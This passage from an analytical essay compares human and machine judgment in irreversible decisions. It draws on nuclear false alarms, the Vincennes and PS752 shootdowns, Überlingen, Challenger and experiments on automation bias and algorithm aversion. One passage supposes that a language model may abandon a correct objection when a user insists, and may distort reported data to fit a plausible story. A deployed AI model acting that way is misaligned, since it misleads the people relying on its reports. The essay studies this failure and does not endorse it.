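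The versions also differ on why a second officer helped. If Ketov or Leonenko is right, Arkhipov judged better because he had stayed where he could see the signal lamp, and the case shows the advantage of giving a second judge different information. If the decisive conversation took place underwater, as in Orlov's account, all the officers knew the same things, and temperament or seniority made the difference.

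### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The clearest evidence about how people resolve a false alarm comes from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado that watches for missiles. On the morning of 9 November 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Senior officers joined an emergency telephone conference. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

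The apparent attack was a test scenario that had got into the live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers had discovered this in a memo to President Carter, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and within 60 seconds officers there had noticed contradictions. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had picked up none of the submarine missiles. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight.

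Brown credited both the duplicate sensor paths and the good judgment of the people involved. But he was reassuring a president, and not everyone accepts his statement that no nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Forden writes that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tension with Moscow was low, so some officers were sceptical from the beginning, which may also have helped.

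The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Armed Services Committee and described the sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines. The cause was a faulty circuit that was randomly replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's outgoing messages.

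All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The same fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it". They also found that confusion had followed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

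People further from the sensors could be much less sceptical. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, Brzezinski's aide Odom woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and told Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. He was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. Kimball's date fits better, because Forden puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Brzezinski had only the numbers that Odom read to him, and he stopped because of new sensor information rather than his own judgment.

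Hart and Goldwater also give a count, which most discussions of near misses lack. NORAD and the other command posts evaluated warnings in telephone conferences with progressively more senior participants.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| On a detection that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
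| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The threat assessments concerned the alarms of 9 November and 3 June, a piece of a falling rocket that radar mistook for a missile on 3 October 1979, and a Soviet training launch on 15 March 1980. The falling rocket led to another early call to Odom, who told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

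### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar equipment worked correctly, but its operators mistook the rocket for an American Trident missile, perhaps one meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch to its neighbours by letter a month earlier, but the news did not reach the operators. Some say the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military, and others say the letter got lost in the post.

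President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden believes that Russia was ready for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. He credits Russia's satellites with ending the alarm, because they were watching the American missile fields and must have shown that there was no mass launch. The rocket was also flying away from Russia. But Forden is inferring this, since few Russian documents are public. Chatham House notes that it isn't clear when Yeltsin became involved, and that in one version officials staged the briefcase scene a day later to show that the armed forces were ready. There is no good evidence that Yeltsin personally judged the alarm to be false.

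### What near misses can show

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear war, so every case on record ended well. Judging officers by these cases alone is a form of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from survivors. Suppose a country has ten serious false alarms, and nuclear war follows if its officers confirm any of them. If the officers correctly reject each alarm 99% of the time, the country has a 90% chance of surviving all ten. If they do so 90% of the time, the chance is 35%. In both cases, historians in a surviving country would find the same record of ten alarms and ten correct judgments. The record is some evidence that officers are reliable, because countries with unreliable officers survive less often, but philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival.

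The number of cases is also small. If four serious alarms all ended well, that record rules out only failure rates above about 53%, with 95% confidence. The 147 lesser conferences in the table rule out rates above about 2%, but a 2% failure rate would still be far too high for nuclear war, and most of those warnings were probably easier to dismiss. Almost no counts exist outside those 18 months. Podvig says Soviet false alarms happened "all the time". NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year.

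Writers also tend to choose successes that have a hero. On 21 June 1978, a computer error in an American radar system set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had been very unlikely because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, and the others should have detected missiles first. The officers who worked this out did much the same job as Petrov but are little known.

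In the American cases, officers identified the false alarms mostly by following procedure. Designers had given the command posts two kinds of sensor and separate paths for some of the data, and the officers compared them. This took competence and calm but very little personal discretion, and a computer can do part of it. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data that went into them. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Petrov relied more on his own judgment. Chatham House accepts that programmers could build his reasoning about the number of missiles into a warning system, but doubts that they could foresee every situation in which such reasoning matters.

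Layers of procedural safeguards may not stay in place. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A few officers in a bunker could have started the retaliation under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Sagan argues that the American false alarms could have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argues that defence officials learned too little from them because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape.

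An officer can also make the right decision for the wrong reasons. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces raised their alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to respond in kind. Historians credit this advice with helping to calm the crisis. But the American warning system had raised no alarm, and some of the relevant intelligence had not reached the people who needed it. Perroots later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert. A system that gave him better information might have led him to a more dangerous decision.

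Apart from B-59, these cases mostly involve people correcting or misreading 20th-century warning systems, some of which failed in crude ways. They are a reason to have people check an unreliable machine against independent evidence, but we can't infer from them whether a person would improve on a much more accurate AI system that had already compared the sensor readings.

None of these cases involved a real attack, so they provide no evidence on whether an officer would wrongly refuse to act on one. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised this problem in 1980. Controllers had quickly recognised false data, but the senators asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

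## Cases in which people made the fatal error

The nuclear false alarms all ended well. In other emergencies, people doing similar work misread accurate data or acted on false data that somebody could have checked, and hundreds of passengers died. These cases are famous because they were disasters, so we can't use them to estimate how often people err, any more than we can use Petrov's alarm. But the evidence is much better, because computers and flight recorders logged events to the second, and investigators could compare what the instruments showed with what the crews believed.

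### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines and displays data from radar and other sensors, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Several crew members believed it was descending towards them.

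The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport to which Iran's air force had recently moved F-14 fighters. An operator on the Vincennes sent a radio query and received a code that the crew associated with F-14s. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the operator had left the query aimed at the airport while the airliner flew on, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached that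 code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and others repeated it. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody pursued it.

The crew member who coordinated tactical information then began announcing a falling altitude at every gap in the conversation, and was eventually shouting. That crew member's display must have shown the altitude rising. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same figures on his console but did not look at them, and later explained that he had "no reason to doubt" people he knew to be reliable. The captain's large screens could not show altitude.

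Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have confused the altitude with the range, which really was falling. Another man misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell into the sea.

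Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, the head of the regional command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the captain already had permission to fire when the report came.

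If Crowe is right, a computer in command might have fired too. Aegis measured altitude correctly but could not identify types of aircraft. A standing instruction told crews to classify everything that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and a program applying that rule would have given this aircraft the same label. The captain had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, whereas a simple program might have fired at 20.

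A second person, the task force commander, approved the attack on condition that the Vincennes first warn the aircraft, but he had no usable live data link and could not verify anything the ship told him. People on the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, were better informed. Two operators there recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner carrying pilgrims. They said they had told the officer in charge of the frigate's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain decided the aircraft was no threat. These judgments were easier to make on the Sides because the aircraft was not flying toward it.

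Crowe at first repeated the false report of a descent to reporters, saying that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew operating a mobile missile launcher near Tehran mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

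In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a forensic team reconstructed the shootdown from Iran's official report, public videos and classified intelligence. The missile launcher's crew had not aligned it properly with north, so its display was wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport to the south-east but seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator took it for a cruise missile and tried to report it to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Twenty seconds later, having received no reply, he fired a missile, and half a minute after that he fired a second.

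Under Iranian procedure, the operator needed the command centre's approval to fire, and without a reply he should not have launched. But the launcher could evidently fire without that approval, so the safeguard depended on a frightened man obeying the rule. An Iranian general later said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

The Canadian team argued that his errors should not have been enough to cause the disaster. The misalignment would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden its climb. Nine airliners had left the same airport earlier that night, and those that the launcher tracked while misaligned would also have appeared in the wrong place, so his commanders had several opportunities to notice the misalignment. About 20 minutes before the launch, the military had also cleared Flight 752 to start its engines. This clearance was meant to prevent misidentification, but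 the team could not establish whether the launcher's crew received the information.

Officials who had hours to think made some of the errors. They expected an American counterattack and put missile crews beside an international airport on the highest alert. Yet they rated the risk of misidentifying a departing airliner as low, and they did not close the airspace over Tehran or warn the airlines.

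The evidence on flight PS752 is weaker than for the Vincennes, because Iran controlled the site and the witnesses and denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane. Ukraine's foreign minister called Iran's final report a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth, according to BBC News' *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*. The Government of Canada's team doubted Iran's story that the launcher became misaligned when the crew moved it 100 metres, but found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without permission.

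### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Russian Tupolev with 60 passengers were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system in which the computers on nearby aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. "It says climb," the Tupolev's copilot remarked. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" When TCAS made its instruction more urgent, the copilot repeated that it was to climb. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions. All 71 people on both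 planes died.

The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) thought the copilot probably understood TCAS and wanted to follow it. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) concluded that he did not object firmly enough to make the pilot in command reconsider. He had no assigned duties on the flight, and nobody in the cockpit doubted who was in charge.

The pilot in command had some grounds for his choice. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The Boeing's operator trained its crews to put TCAS first. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes these conflicting rules as a major factor in the collision.

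The pilot trusted the controller more than the computer, but the controller had much less information. He did not know what TCAS had instructed, and he gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the other plane. He was working alone at two screens ten feet apart because his colleague was resting. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him.

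A year and a half before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Just after it started down, its automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed it to climb, but the crew followed the controller, as one of the crews did at Überlingen. They could see the other jet and dived beneath it, which prevented a collision but seriously injured nine people. Obeying TCAS would have avoided the danger earlier. After Überlingen, the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, recommended that TCAS instructions take priority over a controller's, and that is now the international rule.

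### Errors with time to deliberate

People also make fatal errors when they have hours to decide. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned NASA in a teleconference that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

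The managers who took comfort from a second seal (Section 2) also overruled the engineers, according to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. NASA officials sharply criticised the engineers' recommendation against launching, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that it was useless. A senior manager then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. The NASA executives who gave the final approval did not know about the objections. Challenger launched the next day, and the seven astronauts aboard died.

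Thiokol effectively had a veto, since a NASA official had said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. It gave up this veto under pressure from NASA, an important customer. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to show that night that the launch was unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews they had to show that a launch was safe.

The engineers who opposed launching Challenger could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The discussion covered only the flights with seal damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated from such data that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure. A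 computer could have done this calculation that evening, although it would have been extrapolating to a temperature 22 degrees colder than any previous launch.

American death sentences are a rare case in which researchers have estimated how often people get a grave decision wrong. *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, by Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014), covers the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004 the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. This figure understates the errors, because lawyers and courts look much less hard for mistakes once a defendant no longer faces execution, and more than a third of the 7,482 had left death row with a lesser sentence, usually life in prison.

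Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. They counted only the time each prisoner spent under threat of execution, and estimated that if everyone had remained under that threat, 4.1% would have been exonerated within 21 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, because some innocent prisoners can never prove their innocence. Some exonerated people may be guilty, but Gross and colleagues thought they were outnumbered by innocent people who had not been identified.

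If 4.1% of the 7,482 people sentenced to death were innocent, that is about 307 people. Fewer than two in five of them had been exonerated by 2004, even after years of appeals. Most of the others had probably not been executed. Gross and colleagues believe that the typical innocent defendant ends up serving life in prison, but they think it almost certain that the United States has executed several innocent people.

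The layers of review are not fully independent, because appeal courts mainly examine whether the trial followed the law and usually accept the jury's findings of fact. False testimony that deceived the jury can therefore mislead every later court.

Justice Stephen Breyer cited the 4.1% estimate in a 2015 Supreme Court dissent arguing that the death penalty is probably unconstitutional. The Death Penalty Information Center's list of exonerations since 1973 reached 200 in 2024. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, argued in 2018 that wrongful convictions are much rarer in American criminal justice as a whole, at between 0.016% and 0.062%. His range doesn't refute the 4.1%, since capital murder cases are a small and unusual group, but it is a reason not to apply that figure to other convictions. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI would convict innocent people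 on the same evidence.

### A machine that overrides the pilot

The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground collision avoidance system that takes control from the pilot to prevent a fatal error. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have fainted because a hard turn drained the blood from their brains, and a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. The system, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had fainted during training over Arizona. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

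Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened too readily would have been dangerous in combat, and pilots would have switched it off. The designers therefore ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They limited wrongful activations by having the system wait until almost the last possible moment, when any pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. They found that moment by studying how late test pilots were willing to pull up. The pilot can also override the recovery.

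Giving the machine control works well here for reasons that do not apply to most irreversible decisions. The system needs only the positions of the aircraft and the ground, not a judgment about anyone's intentions. A mistaken activation is usually harmless, because the pilot loses a few seconds and can then dive again. The system has something close to a veto over the pilot's flight path, so its success is better evidence for letting an AI block a missile launch than for letting it order one.

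The flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### Which of these errors an AI would share

It is reasonable for expectations to influence a judgment because, as the earlier calculation showed, an alarm is far more credible in a severe crisis than on a quiet night. An AI given information about the F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend should also have judged an attack more likely than usual. But the Vincennes crew's expectation seems to have changed the altitude they reported, and they then counted the same belief twice by treating that altitude as new evidence of an attack. A conventional program that subtracts one altitude from the next cannot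 make this mistake, but a language model summarising the situation for a captain might, since it produces text that is plausible in context, and an attacking fighter would plausibly be descending.

Before the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the Tupolev's copilot deferred to rank. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers gave their engineers no vote on whether to recommend launching. An AI has no career to protect, and the Tupolev's automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, made its instruction to climb more urgent when the plane kept descending. But developers train language models to follow instructions and satisfy users, so a model may abandon a correct objection when a user insists. Even a persistent warning has limited value if the person in charge can ignore it, as the Tupolev's pilot in command did.

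An AI has the clearest advantage over people when they are under stress. The captain of the Vincennes concentrated on the gunboats because he thought they were the most immediate threat, and the Zurich controller lost track of two aircraft while he was guiding a third. The captain of the submarine B-59, in extreme heat and bad air, apparently believed that war had begun. Software doesn't panic, and it can check the altitude of every aircraft in range on every radar sweep. But it can be overloaded. Iranian officers suggested that too much traffic on their own network may have stopped the operator's message from reaching his command.

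The people who configure an AI would feel the pressure of a launch schedule, even though the AI would not. A manager who wants to launch can lower the confidence that the system requires, or rerun the analysis with different assumptions until the answer is yes. Thiokol's managers did something similar when they asked for a private discussion and came back with a new recommendation. An AI's advantage would be that its first answer could go automatically to the executives with the final say, who in 1986 never learned of the disagreement.

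False inputs would affect both people and AI. An AI connected only to the misaligned launcher near Tehran would also have detected an object approaching from Iraq. Automated Patriot missile batteries made a similar error in 2003, when they misidentified friendly aircraft. The AI would have done better than the operator only if it had given proper weight to the object's speed and climb, or had the list of flights that the military had just cleared for take-off. A human operator could also have used that list.

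## Experiments on people judging alone and checking machine advice

Unlike the historical cases, experiments can measure how often people judge well, because an experimenter can give many people the same problems with known answers and count every error. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s, first by comparing experts with simple formulas, and later by giving people machine advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. The later experiments measure something close to the catch rate, but almost never for irreversible decisions.

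### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as who would succeed in training, break parole or recover from a mental illness. The formulas were often just a weighted sum of a few facts about the person. In all but one study, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

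William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison of experts and formulas with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. The advantage is modest, since the two were about equal in roughly half the studies, but a formula costs almost nothing to run. It also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, unlike a tired or distracted expert.

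Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. If a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Petrov knew a fact of this kind, that the Soviet satellites had been rushed into service. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that had started testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Workers left sooner if they were hired by the managers who overruled the test most often.

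Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders making good decisions within seconds, long disagreed about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it deserves trust under two conditions. The setting must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess masters meet both conditions, while people who make long-range political forecasts do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and still felt sure of his assessments after learning that they predicted almost nothing.

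Someone watching for a nuclear attack cannot meet the second condition, because nobody has ever had feedback on a real one. But a person can be skilled at one part of the job and not another. Faulty data are common and are usually identified within minutes, so NORAD's staff could have become very good at recognising a malfunction without learning anything about recognising an attack.

An AI has the same difficulty. Meehl's formulas worked because researchers could fit them to many past cases with known outcomes, and there are no past cases of nuclear attack by missile. The evidence on formulas is therefore a good reason to let software judge whether a radar track is a missile, a judgment engineers can test thousands of times, but a much weaker reason to let it judge whether a rival government means to start a war.

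### AI and human forecasters in 2026

Forecasting tournaments come closer to that second kind of judgment, because many of their questions concern politics and war. AI has recently matched the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every program. A larger team of all 274 programs did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

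The other main comparison is with "superforecasters", people chosen for being exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them in accuracy by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, on which people might have expected to keep an advantage.

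*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, because the people and programs there forecast in the same season.

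It is less clear what this parity means for irreversible decisions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. A leader considering a strike most needs conditional forecasts of what the other side will do if attacked and what it will do if not. Only one of these forecasts can be checked, because the leader either strikes or doesn't. Tournaments also can't test very small probabilities. They can show whether events to which a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, but not whether the forecaster can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

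### Following a machine that is wrong

People who judge well alone may judge badly once they have a machine's advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the standard source for the two errors that make up automation bias. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An *error of commission* is following the machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

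Eighty students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Half of them also had an automated aid that was usually right, and they knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. The missed events matter most for people who supervise a system "on the loop", because they have to notice problems that the system has not reported.

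Experts also follow wrong machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the advice was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the advice was wrong, but they still chose the right category only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when it was right. The wrong advice may not explain the whole drop, because the study did not measure how the same radiologists would have classified those images without advice.

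Other studies have found much smaller effects. In a 2012 review of mostly medical studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The size of automation bias depends on how hard the task is, how easily people can check the advice and how reliable they think the machine is.

Most of these experiments also leave open whether people defer to machines in particular or to any advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, separated the two by changing only the stated source of the advice. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed one piece of student work that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers believed that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. Teachers needed little expertise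 to find the right grade, because a checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect.

When the grade was too harsh and labelled as a colleague's, teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade. The AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points). When the grade was too generous, the gap was 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, not a reliable difference. Rigissa Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The teachers' answers to questions about the grader's ability fit this explanation, but they answered after grading and may have been justifying the grades they had given.

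Showing teachers a wrong grade made more difference than telling them it came from an AI. Even when the grade was labeled as a human's and the answers were marked for them, teachers corrected only about half of a three-point error. A human reviewer who sees another person's conclusion first may also be a weak check, and requiring a second human signature would not solve the problem.

The difference between harsh and generous grades could matter for warning systems. If officers also saw severity as a sign of competence, they would be slower to correct an AI that overstated a threat than one that understated it, and overstating is the more dangerous error when the decision is whether to launch. But a classroom exercise in which each teacher's reward was a €0.50 donation to charity is weak evidence about officers.

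### Rejecting a machine that is right

In the classic experiments on algorithm aversion, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to earn a bonus from their own forecasts or from those of a statistical model. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than they did. They lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes but were more forgiving of human mistakes. Someone reviewing an AI's warnings might similarly dismiss a correct one because they remember its last false alarm.

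People are not always averse to algorithmic advice. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The exception was a group of experienced forecasters in American national security, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than the lay people did and made less accurate estimates as a result.

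The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending shows that the same reviewers can underuse good advice and still pass on a machine's faults. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

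Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from every pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair one and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that it might lead them to discriminate.

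The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the pattern algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

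Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, which is a problem for a law that relies on it.

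The professionals may have noticed the discrimination but let it through, partly because nobody had made it their job to stop it. They had been warned, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the data used to build them (about 91% against 85%), so people paid for results had a reason to accept the discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

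Both kinds of error are therefore compatible, since a reviewer who gives every recommendation the same moderate weight will follow some bad advice and reject some good advice. Raising or lowering the reviewer's general trust in the machine only reduces one error by increasing the other. A useful reviewer has to trust the machine less when it is wrong, which requires some independent way of telling when it is wrong.

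### Security decisions and the effect of training

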